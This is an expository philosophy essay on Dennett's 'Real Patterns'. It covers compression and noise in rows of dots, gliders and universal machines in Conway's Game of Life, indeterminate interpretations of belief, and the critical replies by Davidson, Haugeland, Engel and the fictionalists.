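People see the bars at a glance because the human visual system has built-in detectors for edges and brightness. Dennett imagined putting the same data in another format by cutting the 900 bits of frame B into groups of four and writing each group as a hexadecimal digit, from 0 to F. With 1 for black, ten black dots and ten white ones become FFC00. A single wrong dot can turn an F into a 7 or a 0 into a 4, and since ten is not a multiple of four, the symbols do not line up with the bars. Hardly anyone would notice a pattern in a page of such symbols, or be able to tell which were errors.

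Recognizing a pattern depends on knowledge as much as eyesight. Expert chess players can glance at a position from a real game and recall it accurately, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Novices find both positions equally hard to recall. Dennett concluded that creatures with other senses or interests might easily perceive patterns that people miss, and that those patterns "would be there all along".

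The compressibility test fits a little awkwardly with Dennett's opening claim that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition. He described the link to observers as loose but unbreakable, but under this test the link is too loose to help decide whether a pattern exists. Observers matter more in how they treat the noise.

Dennett described how attitudes to noise vary. Someone who needs an exact copy of frame A wants the bars together with a list of every exception. Someone else may care that the frame is noisy but not where the noise falls, and for that person "bar code with 25 per cent noise" is a full description, which makes A and C the same pattern. Often people ignore the noise and just see bars. A copy-editor goes further and removes the noise. Dennett included a badly misspelled sentence in his paper and pointed out that he needed the printer to keep the errors in, although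 he didn't mind which errors they were. Computers can do some of the copy-editor's work, but de Rooij and Vitányi's *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* gives removing spelling errors as an example of a task that is impractical unless the program also has outside information, such as knowledge of the language.

The looser attitudes create a problem for the criterion. "Bar code with 25 per cent noise" is much shorter than 900 bits, but so is "50 per cent noise", which describes frame F equally well. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of one of Dennett's books, points out that he considers a single instance of a signal. Randomness is easy to compress if one only wants to reproduce signals of the same statistical kind, because one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. If such descriptions counted, all data would have a pattern. The criterion works only if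 the description is exact or its length includes the information needed to correct its errors.

A simple way to test whether a pattern shortens the description is to add the length of the pattern to the length of the corrections. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, does this for the 16-digit string 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits to state and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12 bits if each correction takes one bit. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying the string out takes 16. Gładziejewski therefore prefers the second pattern, following the principle of minimum description length, which statisticians use to choose between models.

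None of the three candidates is the best. The string is "01101110" written twice, a pattern that takes 8 bits to describe and makes no errors. Counting one bit per error is also too low, as Gładziejewski knows, because the receiver needs to be told where the errors are. With a four-bit address for each error, his preferred candidate would need 16 bits, as many as the string itself. The example is only meant to illustrate the method, but it shows how easily someone comparing a few plausible patterns can overlook a better one.

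Dennett then treated the high-level models of science as compressed descriptions of a system's detailed behavior. These models are rarely exact, and *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates his interpretation and undermines the traditional justification for real patterns.

### Jones and Brown place their bets

Two people can look at the same data and see different patterns. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown, who each use a pattern to bet on the next item in a series. Jones sees a simple pattern of bars in a noisy frame and allows for a high rate of error when he chooses his odds. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise. His pattern is much more complicated, but he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time.

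Brown says his pattern is better and "more real" than Jones's, which he calls a mere appearance. Jones answers that he could not be getting rich from an illusion, and that Brown has to work hard for each prediction. Suppose Jones is wrong 25 per cent of the time and both men bet a dollar on each dot at even odds. Jones then makes an average of 50 cents a bet and Brown makes 90. If Jones can place two bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones comes out ahead.

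Dennett thought there may be no ground for calling one observer right and the other wrong when they see different patterns in the same data. Both patterns are real, and people who look for different things do not always disagree.

Brown has a somewhat stronger case than this suggests. By the formula above, listing the errors for 900 dots takes about 730 bits at a 25 per cent error rate and about 258 at 5 per cent. Brown's exact description is therefore shorter than Jones's as long as his pattern takes less than 472 extra bits to state. His advantage grows with more data, because he has to state the pattern only once. Jones is right that the bars are there, but he would be wrong to say that everything else is random. But the number of bits in a description doesn't measure the computation needed to unpack it, which can be enormous even when the description is very short. The notion of logical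 depth is an attempt to capture this, and Jones can reasonably care about it.

De Rooij and Vitányi make the trade-off between simplicity and error precise. For any data and any permitted amount of error, there is a shortest description that stays within the limit. The data determine the curve of this length against the error, apart from a small effect of the choice of language. A description that is too simple, like Jones's, discards some of the structure, while one that is too detailed includes accidents of the particular sample. To remove noise, de Rooij and Vitányi recommend the simplest description that captures all the structure, though they accept that someone who only wants a small file may reasonably choose a simpler one.

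So the data determine one point on the curve, although nobody can compute exactly where it lies. Jones can choose which pattern to use, but whether it leaves out any structure is not a matter of taste.

People mostly don't choose their place on the curve deliberately. Dennett thought evolution had built such choices into the sense organs and culture had added others. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird has to track insects one at a time, while an anteater can treat an ant-infested patch of ground as a quantity of food, much as people treat porridge. Each animal divides up the world in a way that suits how it feeds, though the ants are the same in both cases. The right balance depends on how quickly the animal can spot the pattern, how dangerous mistakes are, and how much effort it can spare.

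Scientists make similar choices. Engineers use Newton's mechanics for most purposes, although Einstein's is more accurate. Economists assume that people in markets are perfectly rational and perfectly informed, and accept a high error rate to get a model they can calculate with.

In some sciences, researchers accept both the simple and the complicated patterns. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, describes measurements of the height of the sea's surface around the globe. The simplest pattern is an ellipsoid, about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers explain by the Earth's rotation. A more complicated pattern of broad hills and valleys, with the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka, comes from the uneven distribution of mass inside the Earth. Tides, currents and winds cause finer patterns still. Each more detailed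 pattern leaves less noise, and oceanographers keep them all because each is evidence of a different cause. If Brown's regularity came from a separate process, he and Jones could likewise both be right, without any appeal to taste.

Gładziejewski draws a natural line between the objective and observer-dependent parts of Dennett's account. Whether a program reproduces the data, and how long the program is, are objective facts. But there are usually many efficient ways to compress the same data, and people choose among them according to their goals and limits. Dennett could therefore say that beliefs are objectively there and still allow interpreters to describe the same person differently.

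Compressibility does not provide a way to tell which patterns the data contain. Suñé and Martínez point out that the shortest description captures all the regularities, while scientists usually want one of them. Geneticists study CpG islands, stretches of DNA in which the letters C and G occur together unusually often, although knowing where the islands are is not enough to write out a genome. Scientists also cannot isolate such a pattern by taking the noise-free part of the shortest description. In the worm *C. elegans*, some stretches of DNA have clusters of the letters A or T about every ten letters. The spacing may be ten rather than twenty partly by accident, and would then count as noise, but it belongs to the pattern that biologists care about. McAllister goes much further and argues that no criterion separates real patterns from spurious ones, so if any pattern in the data is real,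 all of them are.

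## 1991: From moving shapes in the Game of Life to beliefs

To get from rows of dots to beliefs, Dennett used an example that lies between them, the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Horton Conway devised in 1970. It has no players in the ordinary sense. Someone chooses which cells of a square grid are ON at the start, and everything after that follows from one rule. Time advances in ticks. What a cell does at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, are ON now:

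- If exactly two are ON, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are ON, the cell will be ON, whatever it was before.
- In every other case, the cell will be OFF.

This rule is the whole physics of the grid. Dennett suggested thinking of it in terms of births and deaths. An empty cell with three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell dies of isolation if it has fewer than two, or of overcrowding if it has more than three. Anyone who knows the state of every cell can work out the next state exactly. The grid is a good place to ask what exists because nothing on it is hidden, so people who disagree cannot blame their disagreement on unknown facts.

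### A glider in four ticks

The smallest shape that travels is the glider, which consists of five ON cells. Here # marks a cell that is ON:

```
Start      Tick 1     Tick 2     Tick 3     Tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
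```

At the first tick, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the bottom row each have only one ON neighbour, so they go OFF. The other three ON cells have two or three and stay ON. Two OFF cells have exactly three ON neighbours and come ON. Every later tick also turns two cells OFF and two ON. After four ticks the original shape reappears one cell down and one to the right, and none of the five original cells has stayed ON the whole time.

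In terms of cells alone, nothing has moved, because each cell is a fixed place on the grid that can only switch on and off. Yet it is natural to say that one glider has moved south-east, changing shape on the way. Life enthusiasts also talk about "eaters", shapes that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair themselves. The world then has one glider fewer but the same number of cells. Dennett called this move from cells to gliders and eaters an ontological shift, a change in what one takes to exist. He left readers to decide whether the motion is real, given that flashing lights on a screen are the standard example of what psychologists call apparent motion.

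Gliders may seem especially insubstantial because they do not keep the same cells. Runestone Academy's *Realism*, a textbook page about Life, responds to this doubt by comparing gliders to hurricanes, which are patterns of air flow, and to people, who do not keep the same cells over time either. The comparison works against anyone who thinks that a thing cannot outlast its parts, but not against someone who already thinks that a hurricane is only air.

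The rule for cells has no exceptions, but generalisations about gliders do. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks unless something, such as stray debris, disrupts it. No influence crosses the grid faster than one cell per tick, so a glider is safe for the next 400 ticks if a square of about 800 × 800 cells around its destination contains nothing else. But checking this means inspecting 640,000 cells. People who think in terms of gliders skip the inspection and say that gliders "usually" move this way.

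### Counting bits and counting steps

To see how much the glider level saves, suppose a single glider starts near the top left corner of a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 cells and moves toward the bottom right for 400 ticks. The bit map gives the state of every cell at every tick.

| Description | Bits | Work needed to find the glider at tick 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bit map of all 400 ticks | 400,000,000 | None, apart from looking it up |
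| Five starting cells, with the rule for cells | About 100 | 400 million cell updates, or about 10,000 with a shortcut |
| Position, heading and phase of the glider, with the law for gliders | About 24 | One division and two additions |

Picking out one cell in a million takes 20 bits, so listing a glider's five ON cells takes 100. Describing it as a glider takes 24 bits, with 20 for its position, two for which of the four diagonals it follows, and two for which of its four phases it is in. These figures leave out the bits needed to state the two laws. The rule for cells fits into 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's present state with a number of ON neighbours from zero to eight. The law for gliders takes more because it has to include the glider's shapes. With just one glider on the grid, the extra bits probably use up most or all of the 76 saved. A hundred gliders well apart from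 one another take 10,000 bits as cells and 2,400 as gliders, so the saving is clear.

Even so, both short descriptions take up less than a millionth of the space of the bit map, so the difference in their lengths is small by comparison. They differ far more in the work they require. Applying the rule to every cell takes a million updates per tick. Updating only the 25 or so cells in and around the glider still takes 10,000 updates over the 400 ticks. Someone who knows about gliders can divide 400 by four and add the result, 100, to the row and the column. For a run a thousand times as long, on a large enough grid, updating only the cells in and around the glider would take ten million updates, while the calculation with gliders would be no longer than before.

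The compression test misses this difference because it counts bits and ignores computing steps. A description must reproduce all the data to pass, and printing all 400 grids means printing 400 million cells whichever description is used. The glider law is useful to someone who wants to know one thing about the future without computing every step in between. Dennett moved from one kind of saving to the other without comment. When he later described the "scale of compression" that a higher level can offer, his figures were for calculation. Logical depth comes closer to what he needed here.

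Aames (2021) argues in *Real Pattern Emergence* that such a saving does not matter only to creatures that calculate slowly. On this account, an emergent pattern carries more information than a description of the parts because it supports predictions about countless arrangements of the parts that never come about. For example, a glider can start in about 16 million ways on the grid above, and one law covers nearly all of them, except those too near the edge. But the claim about information seems too strong. A record of one run leaves out the other starts, but the rule for cells covers them too, along with everything else that can happen on the grid. The rule does not show that these starts are all alike, however, until someone works through the cases.

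### From gliders to a game of chess

Gliders and eaters can serve as parts of larger machines, the most impressive of which is a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a fixed table of instructions. A universal one can imitate any other, given a description of it, and so can compute anything that is computable. When Dennett wrote, mathematicians had proved that such a machine was possible in Life, but nobody had built one. William Poundstone, whose book on the game Dennett relied on, estimated that a machine that could also reproduce itself would need about 10¹³ cells. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres wide. Someone far enough away to see the whole screen would see the cells blur into a haze, like a galaxy.

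People have since built these computers. LifeWiki's *Universal computer* describes one that Paul Chapman made in 2002 and another that Adam Goucher made in 2009. Rendell's *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* presents a machine he completed in 2010, ten years after a smaller one with three symbols and three internal states. The tape is made of compartments that each hold up to three gliders, which bounce back and forth between two streams of other gliders.

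The spacing of these streams is a good example of how a designer can reason at this level, without using the rule for individual cells, and still build a machine that works. The guns that produce the streams fire every 30 ticks, so a trapped glider's round trip has to take a multiple of 30 ticks. It also has to take a multiple of four, so that the glider comes back in the same phase. The smallest number that meets both conditions is 60, or 30 ticks each way. But a glider takes four ticks to cross one cell, so the streams would have to be seven and a half cells apart, which is impossible. The next candidate, 120, puts them 15 cells apart, which Rendell gives as the minimum.

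A universal machine can run any chess program, and Dennett imagined one on the Life grid playing chess against itself. An observer who had no idea what it was could make no sense of it. An observer who guessed that it was a computer could ignore the gliders, think in terms of symbols and machine states, and predict its next steps by treating it as a Turing machine. An observer who also realised that it was playing chess could predict its next move even more quickly by taking the intentional stance and looking for White's best move. If that move were "rook takes queen", the observer would expect the next stream of gliders to be the one that stands for it.

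The observer needs a scheme that says which gliders stand for which symbols, and has to work it out much as a cryptographer breaks a code. Looking harder at the screen won't reveal it, so Dennett called such patterns intellectual rather than visual. Predictions also become riskier on the way from cells to chess, because debris can still break the machine, and the program may play badly even if the machine stays intact. In return, the observer can think about one chess position instead of following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, which would take about 10¹⁸ updates.

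### Where is the pattern of belief?

Dennett thought the saving was just as great in ordinary life. It is easy to predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but hopeless to do so by tracing the light and the nerve signals. His argument from the Game of Life to people was meant to show only that his view of belief was "quite possibly right", because a parallel view is clearly right about simpler cases.

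A belief is more like the law that covers all gliders than like a single glider. The philosopher Mark Richard had taken the patterns in behaviour to be individual psychological laws. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) answered that nobody learns large numbers of such laws. Instead, people assume rationality and can then generate as many predictions as they like, as needed. The pattern is the success of a great many of these predictions, with some noise, and no single success matters much. Dennett accepted that an unimaginably long list of physical conditions could match any prediction about beliefs. But he pointed out that the same is true of "herbivore", and he regarded the patterns that biologists describe as perfectly real.

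Proponents of all five positions that Dennett compared in 1991 accept that people are, or at least seem to be, very successful at predicting one another by talking about beliefs. They disagree about where the pattern is and what this success implies.

- Fodor puts it in the brain, in structures that resemble sentences. Unless they are there, beliefs are not real.
- Davidson finds it in what people say and do, as an interpreter makes sense of it. Attributions of belief are objectively true or false, even though interpreters can state the same facts in different ways.
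- Dennett finds it in the same place, but thinks that one person's behaviour may contain two patterns that conflict.
- Rorty locates it in the eyes of the interpreters, so that its success is no evidence of anything beyond their agreement.
- Churchland agrees that the pattern works, but expects neuroscientists to find a much better one, after which people will give up the idea of belief.

Dennett argued against Rorty that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart represents the coast accurately. He thought we also need to explain why people who interpret one another in terms of beliefs do better than people who use astrology. Astrologers see an elaborate system of patterns in events too, but while some people have grown rich by selling those patterns, nobody has done so by betting on them.

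Rorty could reply that betting is itself one of our standards, and that nobody can step outside all standards to certify it. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, agreed with Rorty that nobody can do this, and that the people who judge by the standards of science are products of the culture that has them, but he did not think this was a reason to stop judging. Agreeing with Rorty does little to weaken his argument here, since astrologers make predictions too and can hardly object to a comparison of results.

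Dennett regarded Churchland's forecast as a hunch. He had no doubt that neuroscientists would be able to explain some of what now counts as noise in human behaviour, but he thought a nearly neuron-by-neuron description would be so cumbersome that few people would want it. Churchland allows that people might keep talking about beliefs in daily life, but denies that there are any. Dennett had a stronger reply to that denial. By his own criterion, a more accurate pattern does not make a simpler one in the same data unreal, so beliefs could be real even if Churchland's forecast came true.

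### Order without a rule behind it

Fodor's position rests on the natural thought that if an orderly pattern shows through a lot of noise, something orderly must be producing it. He supposed that a hidden process lies behind people's actions. The pattern is quite pure in that process, but slips, mistakes and errors of observation partly obscure it. The six frames of dots came about in this way.

Dennett agreed that this is often the right explanation in science, but he thought a pattern can also be the combined effect of very many small causes, none of which resembles it. He had in mind a kind of regularity that philosophers had mostly neglected, between the motion of planets under physical law and the behaviour of someone who looks up a rule and follows it. Natural selection and learning produce such regularities by preserving whatever works well. Birds' wings conform to the principles of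 aerodynamics, although nothing in the bird represents those principles. In the same way, a brain might settle into sound habits of reasoning without containing any rules of reasoning.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had already argued something similar about Aristotle's account of practical reasoning, in which a person moves from a goal and a fact to an action. She thought the account would generally be absurd as a description of what goes through people's minds, but was interesting because it describes an order that is there whenever people act with intentions.

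Dennett made a second set of frames to show how this can happen. In the first frame, black dots are most concentrated around five evenly spaced columns and thin out gradually on either side, so there are no edges. He then applied a simple contrast enhancer, which places a window one dot wide and three dots high at random on the frame and gives all three dots the colour of the majority. After many repetitions, sharp bars appear.

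A short calculation shows why. If each dot in a column has probability *p* of being black, at least two of the three dots in the window are black with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Where 70 per cent of the dots are black, one round of voting raises the figure to about 78 per cent, and a second to about 88. Where 40 per cent are black, it falls to about 35 and then 28. The second-round figures are rough because neighbouring dots are no longer independent after the first round. Columns more than half black therefore turn almost solid black, the others turn almost white, and an edge forms where the proportion passes one half, although the procedure doesn't specify where edges should go.

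A careful observer could tell the two sets of frames apart, because the enhancer sometimes puts an edge a dot or so to one side. Dennett accepted this but thought it could still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as bar code. The example proves less than it may seem to, because the voting produces the sharp edges but not the even spacing, which was there from the start in the five thick columns he had put there. Fodor could say that the spacing is the real pattern and that it has an orderly source. The frames do show that a clear-cut pattern can come from a process that is not clear-cut.

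For Dennett's purpose this may be enough, since Fodor's case depends heavily on how clear-cut beliefs seem to be. Dennett and Churchland both thought that words do for beliefs what the enhancer does for dots. Brain states are complicated and shade into one another, but people have to describe them with a stock of separate words, which makes them look more definite than they are. On this view, a sentence like "She believes that he is lying" is an indirect measurement of a very complex set of dispositions, not a report of a sentence in her head.

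In 1994 Dennett added an argument about the order of discovery. He imagined that scientists had found "belief boxes" that control what people do, and nearly identical boxes in redwood trees that do nothing. They would then have had reason to start from the boxes and treat behaviour as secondary. In fact people noticed the regularity in behaviour, and researchers look inside the head for whatever explains it. Fodor could still be right about what they will find, but the argument undermines his claim that beliefs are real only if they find it.

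### Two good interpretations of Ella

If no inner sentences settle what someone believes, two interpreters may disagree about it with no fact to show which of them is right. The idea comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that two translation manuals for a language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* states the general conclusion that there is never just one correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

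Dennett developed this through Jones and Brown, the characters who had earlier bet on rows of dots. Each now attributes beliefs, desires and habits of mind to a woman called Ella and uses this interpretation to predict what she will do. The two interpretations agree in outline but not in every detail.

Suppose that Brown and Jones each make 1,000 predictions. They make the same prediction 900 times and are right in 850 of those cases. In the other 100, Brown alone is right 40 times, Jones alone is right 40 times, and both are wrong 20 times. Each has been right 890 times, and each attributes his failures to noise. (These numbers are an illustration; Dennett gave none.) If Brown's 40 successes were all about serious decisions and Jones's were all about restaurants, a third interpreter could follow each man where he is strong and be right 930 times. Dennett therefore specified that no pattern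 in the successes would let either man improve his interpretation.

In one momentous case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. Dennett denied that her suicide would show that Brown understood her better. Jones treats his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster, and neither is making a special excuse. The suicide would matter more to Ella and her friends than her dinner order, but that does not make Brown's success stronger evidence for his whole interpretation.

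Signs favouring Brown would surely appear in the last moments before she acted. Dennett accepted this, and even that a detailed enough study of her body and brain might have predicted those signs much earlier. But such a study would have meant leaving the intentional stance, and Brown and Jones had both agreed to ignore those details in order to make practical predictions. Warning signs also appear just before any wrong prediction fails, including Brown's.

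Dennett claimed that two reliable and compact interpretations could disagree on crucial cases, and that no deeper fact would make one of them the true account of what Ella believed. He still thought that some interpretations are wrong, such as those of an interpreter who has to keep inventing bizarre beliefs to explain away his mistakes. He compared the disagreement with an earlier example, in which two people agree exactly on what a device will do but take it for different Turing machines. Both think that it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which of its actions are the errors. Dennett thought there was no answer to which machine it really is.

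### Are interpretations like temperature scales?

Davidson also accepted that interpretation is indeterminate, but did not think this threatened realism. The air can be both 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without temperature being unreal. People use numbers to keep track of relations among objects, such as one being twice as heavy as another, and many sets of numbers do this equally well. He argued that people use their own sentences in the same way when they describe someone's beliefs, so two quite different sets of sentences may keep track of the same person's thoughts.

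In one of Davidson's examples, an interpreter can take someone's word "Rome" to refer either to Rome or to an area 100 miles south of Rome. The second reading works if the interpreter also takes "is a city in Italy" to mean "is an area 100 miles south of a city in Italy". The sentence "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before. Davidson also mentioned that he called some things green that other people called blue. He might have been wrong about the colours, or he might have meant something slightly different by the words. An interpreter can accept either account by adjusting other parts of the interpretation.

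A Celsius reading can always be converted to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so the choice of scale never changes the prediction of whether a pond will freeze. No such formula converts Jones's interpretation of Ella into Brown's, because the two give different predictions of what she will do. If two thermometers gave conflicting predictions about the pond, one of them would be faulty, but Dennett held that neither interpretation of Ella's beliefs need be wrong. He therefore thought that the comparison with scales was flawed and that he was less of a realist than Davidson.

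In a reply, Davidson called the issue of prediction "something of a red herring". Nobody can predict an action from a list of beliefs and desires alone. One also needs to know how strong they are and to have a theory of how they lead to action, and he doubted that strict laws of this kind exist. Two people could therefore attribute the same beliefs and desires to Ella and still make different predictions. He concluded that different predictions do not prove that different beliefs were attributed, and that Dennett had given no reason to deny that there are objective grounds for choosing between conflicting attributions.

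The reply is correct but limited. Dennett stipulated both that Brown and Jones attribute different beliefs and that they make different predictions; he did not infer the first from the second. Neither philosopher settles whether two such interpretations could remain equally good in the long run. Davidson does not show that one must eventually prove better. Dennett argues only that a permanent tie is possible if Fodor is wrong and interpretation always involves some idealisation, and he does not describe any actual person who has two equally good interpretations. The example does show that the comparison with temperature scales would not cover every case if there were such ties.

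Davidson also thought that Dennett had conflated the question of whether beliefs are things with the question of whether there is a correct answer to whether someone has a given belief. He said that beliefs are not things, because having a belief is being in a certain state, and this no more requires an extra object than weighing eight pounds does. He had no objection to calling patterns real, but if having a belief consists in showing a real pattern, he saw nothing second-rate about having a belief. He also objected that patterns, being abstract, cannot cause anything, whereas beliefs can.

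There is better evidence for a milder kind of indeterminacy. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a Frenchman, Pierre, who has heard that Londres is pretty. Pierre later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there, and says that London is not pretty, without realising that it is Londres. Dennett remarked that readers know exactly what state of mind Pierre is in and have trouble only when they try to list the propositions he believes. Dennett thought that talk of belief is too idealised to settle whether Pierre believes that London is pretty, much as biologists cannot always say whether two kinds of gull are separate species.

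This is also a problem for the comparison with measurement. In theory, propositions are as distinct from one another as whole numbers, but people can pick them out only by using sentences of some language, so Dennett thought them "more like dollars than numbers". Davidson acknowledged a related flaw. Two people can agree on what the numbers are before they measure anything, but they cannot agree on what their sentences mean without already interpreting each other. He concluded that mutual interpretation is the only standard there is, and did not think this stopped judgements about belief from being objective.

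Engel thought Davidson's notion of a pattern more realist than Dennett's, but still not realist enough. His main complaint was that Dennett avoided saying exactly how the level of beliefs is related to the physical levels below it. The builder of a chess computer in the Game of Life could explain which gliders stand for a rook, how the guns and eaters move them, and how all of this follows from the rule for cells. Dennett had no comparable account of how neurons give rise to the belief that it will rain, and his comparison of people with the chess computer assumes that such an account exists.

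## 1993 to 2022: The objection that patterns are no more than useful fictions

Several of Dennett's critics in the 1990s suspected that calling a pattern "real" because it shortens a description or supports good predictions merely endorses a useful way of talking. Some later philosophers concluded that talk of belief is a useful fiction and saw nothing wrong with that. Dennett did not accept either description of his view.

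### What makes it possible to get a pattern wrong?

John Haugeland raised an early objection in "Pattern and Being", his chapter in the 1993 volume *Dennett and His Critics*. In "Real Patterns", Dennett had described a pattern both as something a perceiver might recognise and as something that allows a description shorter than the bit map. Haugeland concentrated on recognition. Someone who greets a friend across the street may find that he has greeted a stranger, so seeming to recognise someone is different from recognising them. If patterns are whatever perceivers recognise, there must be a standard for when a perceiver is mistaken. Otherwise a pattern exists wherever anyone thinks he sees one, and calling it real adds nothing.

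Anyone who doubts the bars in the rows of dots can check by counting the dots. Many patterns cannot be checked from their elements alone. On a bad telephone line "bat" and "pat" may sound exactly alike, and a listener who hears "bat" is right only if the speaker was using that word. The listener has to judge this from the rest of the sentence. Haugeland held that the standard of correctness for a pattern can come from the larger pattern to which it belongs.

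In *Reading for Feburary*, an online discussion opened by Streetlight (2016), one contributor illustrates the idea with an anthropologist who discovers that people elsewhere are playing chess with unfamiliar equipment. Whatever its shape or material, a piece is a bishop because it moves as bishops must in a game that follows the rules. If a supposed bishop moves straight ahead, the observer has to conclude that he has misidentified the piece, that a player has broken the rules, or that the game isn't chess. An observer who would accept any move could never be wrong about bishops, and so would not be recognising them. Haugeland's recognisers therefore have to be committed to a standard, meaning that they will not let violations pass.

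Haugeland later developed this into an account of two skills, which *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* sets out. A chess player needs the everyday skill of telling a diagonal move from a straight one, and also a "resilient ability" to tell whether the moves follow the rules. In his view, everyday recognition is objective only in someone who has both skills.

The standard for beliefs is rationality. An interpreter who ends up attributing wildly inconsistent beliefs to Ella should suspect his interpretation before he suspects her. One participant in the online discussion worried that this makes rationality more basic than pattern, so that rationality itself needs explaining. Another answered that neither is more basic, since nobody can identify the pieces without the rules or find the rules at work without the pieces. The same contributor describes Haugeland as an avowed realist.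 Haugeland's complaint was that Dennett's definition did not do enough to show that patterns aren't fictions.

According to Engel, Haugeland also thought that Dennett wavered about what is supposed to be real. Nobody doubts that the birds in a flock are real, but the V they make in the sky may be a feature of the flock or only something that people see there. If it is only something people see, patterns are in the eye of the beholder, as Rorty held.

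Dennett replied in the same volume, and Engel thought that Dennett could answer this last point. A pattern exists if the data are not random, so that something could in principle pick up the regularity, even if there is no actual observer. Dennett was willing to treat the whole universe as a potential observer. He also came to think that "interpretation" was a misleading word, since it suggests that the regularity is mental. He preferred "transduction", the engineering term for turning a signal from one form into another, as a telephone receiver turns current into sound.

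This answers the worry that patterns vanish when nobody is looking, but it accounts less well for mistakes. A microphone registers sounds but cannot mishear them. Compression supplies a standard for some errors, because someone who says that the bars are twelve dots wide will need far more corrections than someone who says ten. It cannot decide between two descriptions that do equally well. Dennett had already described a device that two people take for different Turing machines, each counting different actions of the device as its errors. Haugeland could say that one of them is right if the device has a job and its users hold it to that job. Dennett accepted that there may be no answer.

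### Engel's demand for a law

Engel called Dennett's position "patternalism", a name he took from the philosopher Georges Rey, and thought that talk of transduction made its problems worse. A telephone works because a law relates the current to the sound. If people somehow transduce what goes on in a brain into a pattern of beliefs, there should also be laws linking kinds of brain state to kinds of belief. Dennett would then be close to Fodor, or to Churchland, who would expect to drop the vocabulary of belief once scientists knew the laws. If there are no such laws, the match between the beliefs people attribute and the workings of brains looks like a coincidence. Engel compared this to the doctrine of the seventeenth-century philosopher Malebranche, who held that God intervenes on each occasion to make mind and body correspond.

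Davidson had denied that strict laws link mind and brain. Engel found this no more satisfactory, because it leaves the match between the two as a fact nobody can explain.

The Game of Life suggests a way out of this dilemma. The match between cells and chess moves is no coincidence, because the rule for cells and the design of the machine determine it without any extra law. Yet the arrangements of cells that could stand for a given move have no common feature that can be stated briefly in terms of cells, because differently built machines could use different codes. Similarly, each person's brain might determine the pattern in that person's behaviour without any general law that pairs brain states with beliefs. Engel could fairly reply that the example shows only that this is possible.

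Engel extended the objection to Dennett's theory of consciousness. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett denied that experience comes together in a central place in the mind and that it has private qualities, yet he claimed to have explained a real phenomenon. Engel thought Dennett could reconcile these claims by treating consciousness as another pattern. But he thought that the better one can characterise the different kinds of consciousness, the harder it is to say they are only patterns. This step seems doubtful, since meteorologists sort hurricanes into five categories by wind speed, and hurricanes are still patterns in the air.

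Three essays in *Dennett's Philosophy*, a collection published in 2000, returned to the question of realism. Christopher Viger found both instrumentalist and realist strands in Dennett's work. Timothy Kenyon allowed that something can depend on minds and still be real. Dollars, for example, would not exist without people who treat them as money, but a tenant can really be short of them. William Seager treated patterns as basic. If he is right, calling something "only a pattern" is no criticism, because nothing is more solid than a pattern. But then calling beliefs patterns no longer explains how they differ from electrons, which is what the critics wanted to know.

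### Belief according to the story

Other philosophers decided that fiction was a good model for talk about the mind. *Mental Fictionalism: Philosophical Explorations* (2022), edited by Tamás Demeter, Ted Parent and Adam Toon, contains eighteen essays for and against this idea. The opening chapter, "Mental Fictionalism" by Meg Wallace (not the Wallace who writes about fluids), dates from 2007. It addresses readers who find the case against beliefs persuasive but don't want to give up the word.

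Such readers, she suggests, can treat talk about the mind as most people treat talk about Superman. "Superman wears blue tights" is a fine thing to say even though there is no Superman, because it is short for a claim about what happens in the comics. Likewise, "Joe believes there is beer in the fridge" can be short for:

In the fiction *f*, Joe believes there is beer in the fridge.

Here *f* is folk psychology, the everyday theory that explains people's actions by their beliefs and desires. The longer sentence can be true even if nobody has ever believed anything. Wallace leaves open whether people already mean this when they talk about beliefs or should start to mean it.

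She argues that fictionalism suits the mind better than some other subjects. A fictionalist about morality has to choose between Kant's story and the utilitarians', whereas there is only one folk psychology. Gaps in the story also matter less for the mind. Conan Doyle never says what soap Sherlock Holmes uses, and a story about numbers with gaps like that would be a poor guide to mathematics, but people's beliefs have gaps too. Most people have no belief about how many hairs Wallace has on her head.

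Wallace expected readers to object that this is just Dennett's instrumentalism, and she listed several differences. Ordinary people do not credit thermostats with beliefs, so thermostats have none in the story, whereas Dennett allows them a few. Ordinary people do not assume that everyone is ideally rational, so the story escapes one of Stich's objections. She also makes a claim about what sentences mean, which Dennett does not. Her argument is weaker when she says that Dennett's view leaves it unclear whether statements about belief are definitely true or false, since they depend on someone's taking the intentional stance. By 1981, Dennett held that the strategy succeeds whether or not anyone chooses to use it.

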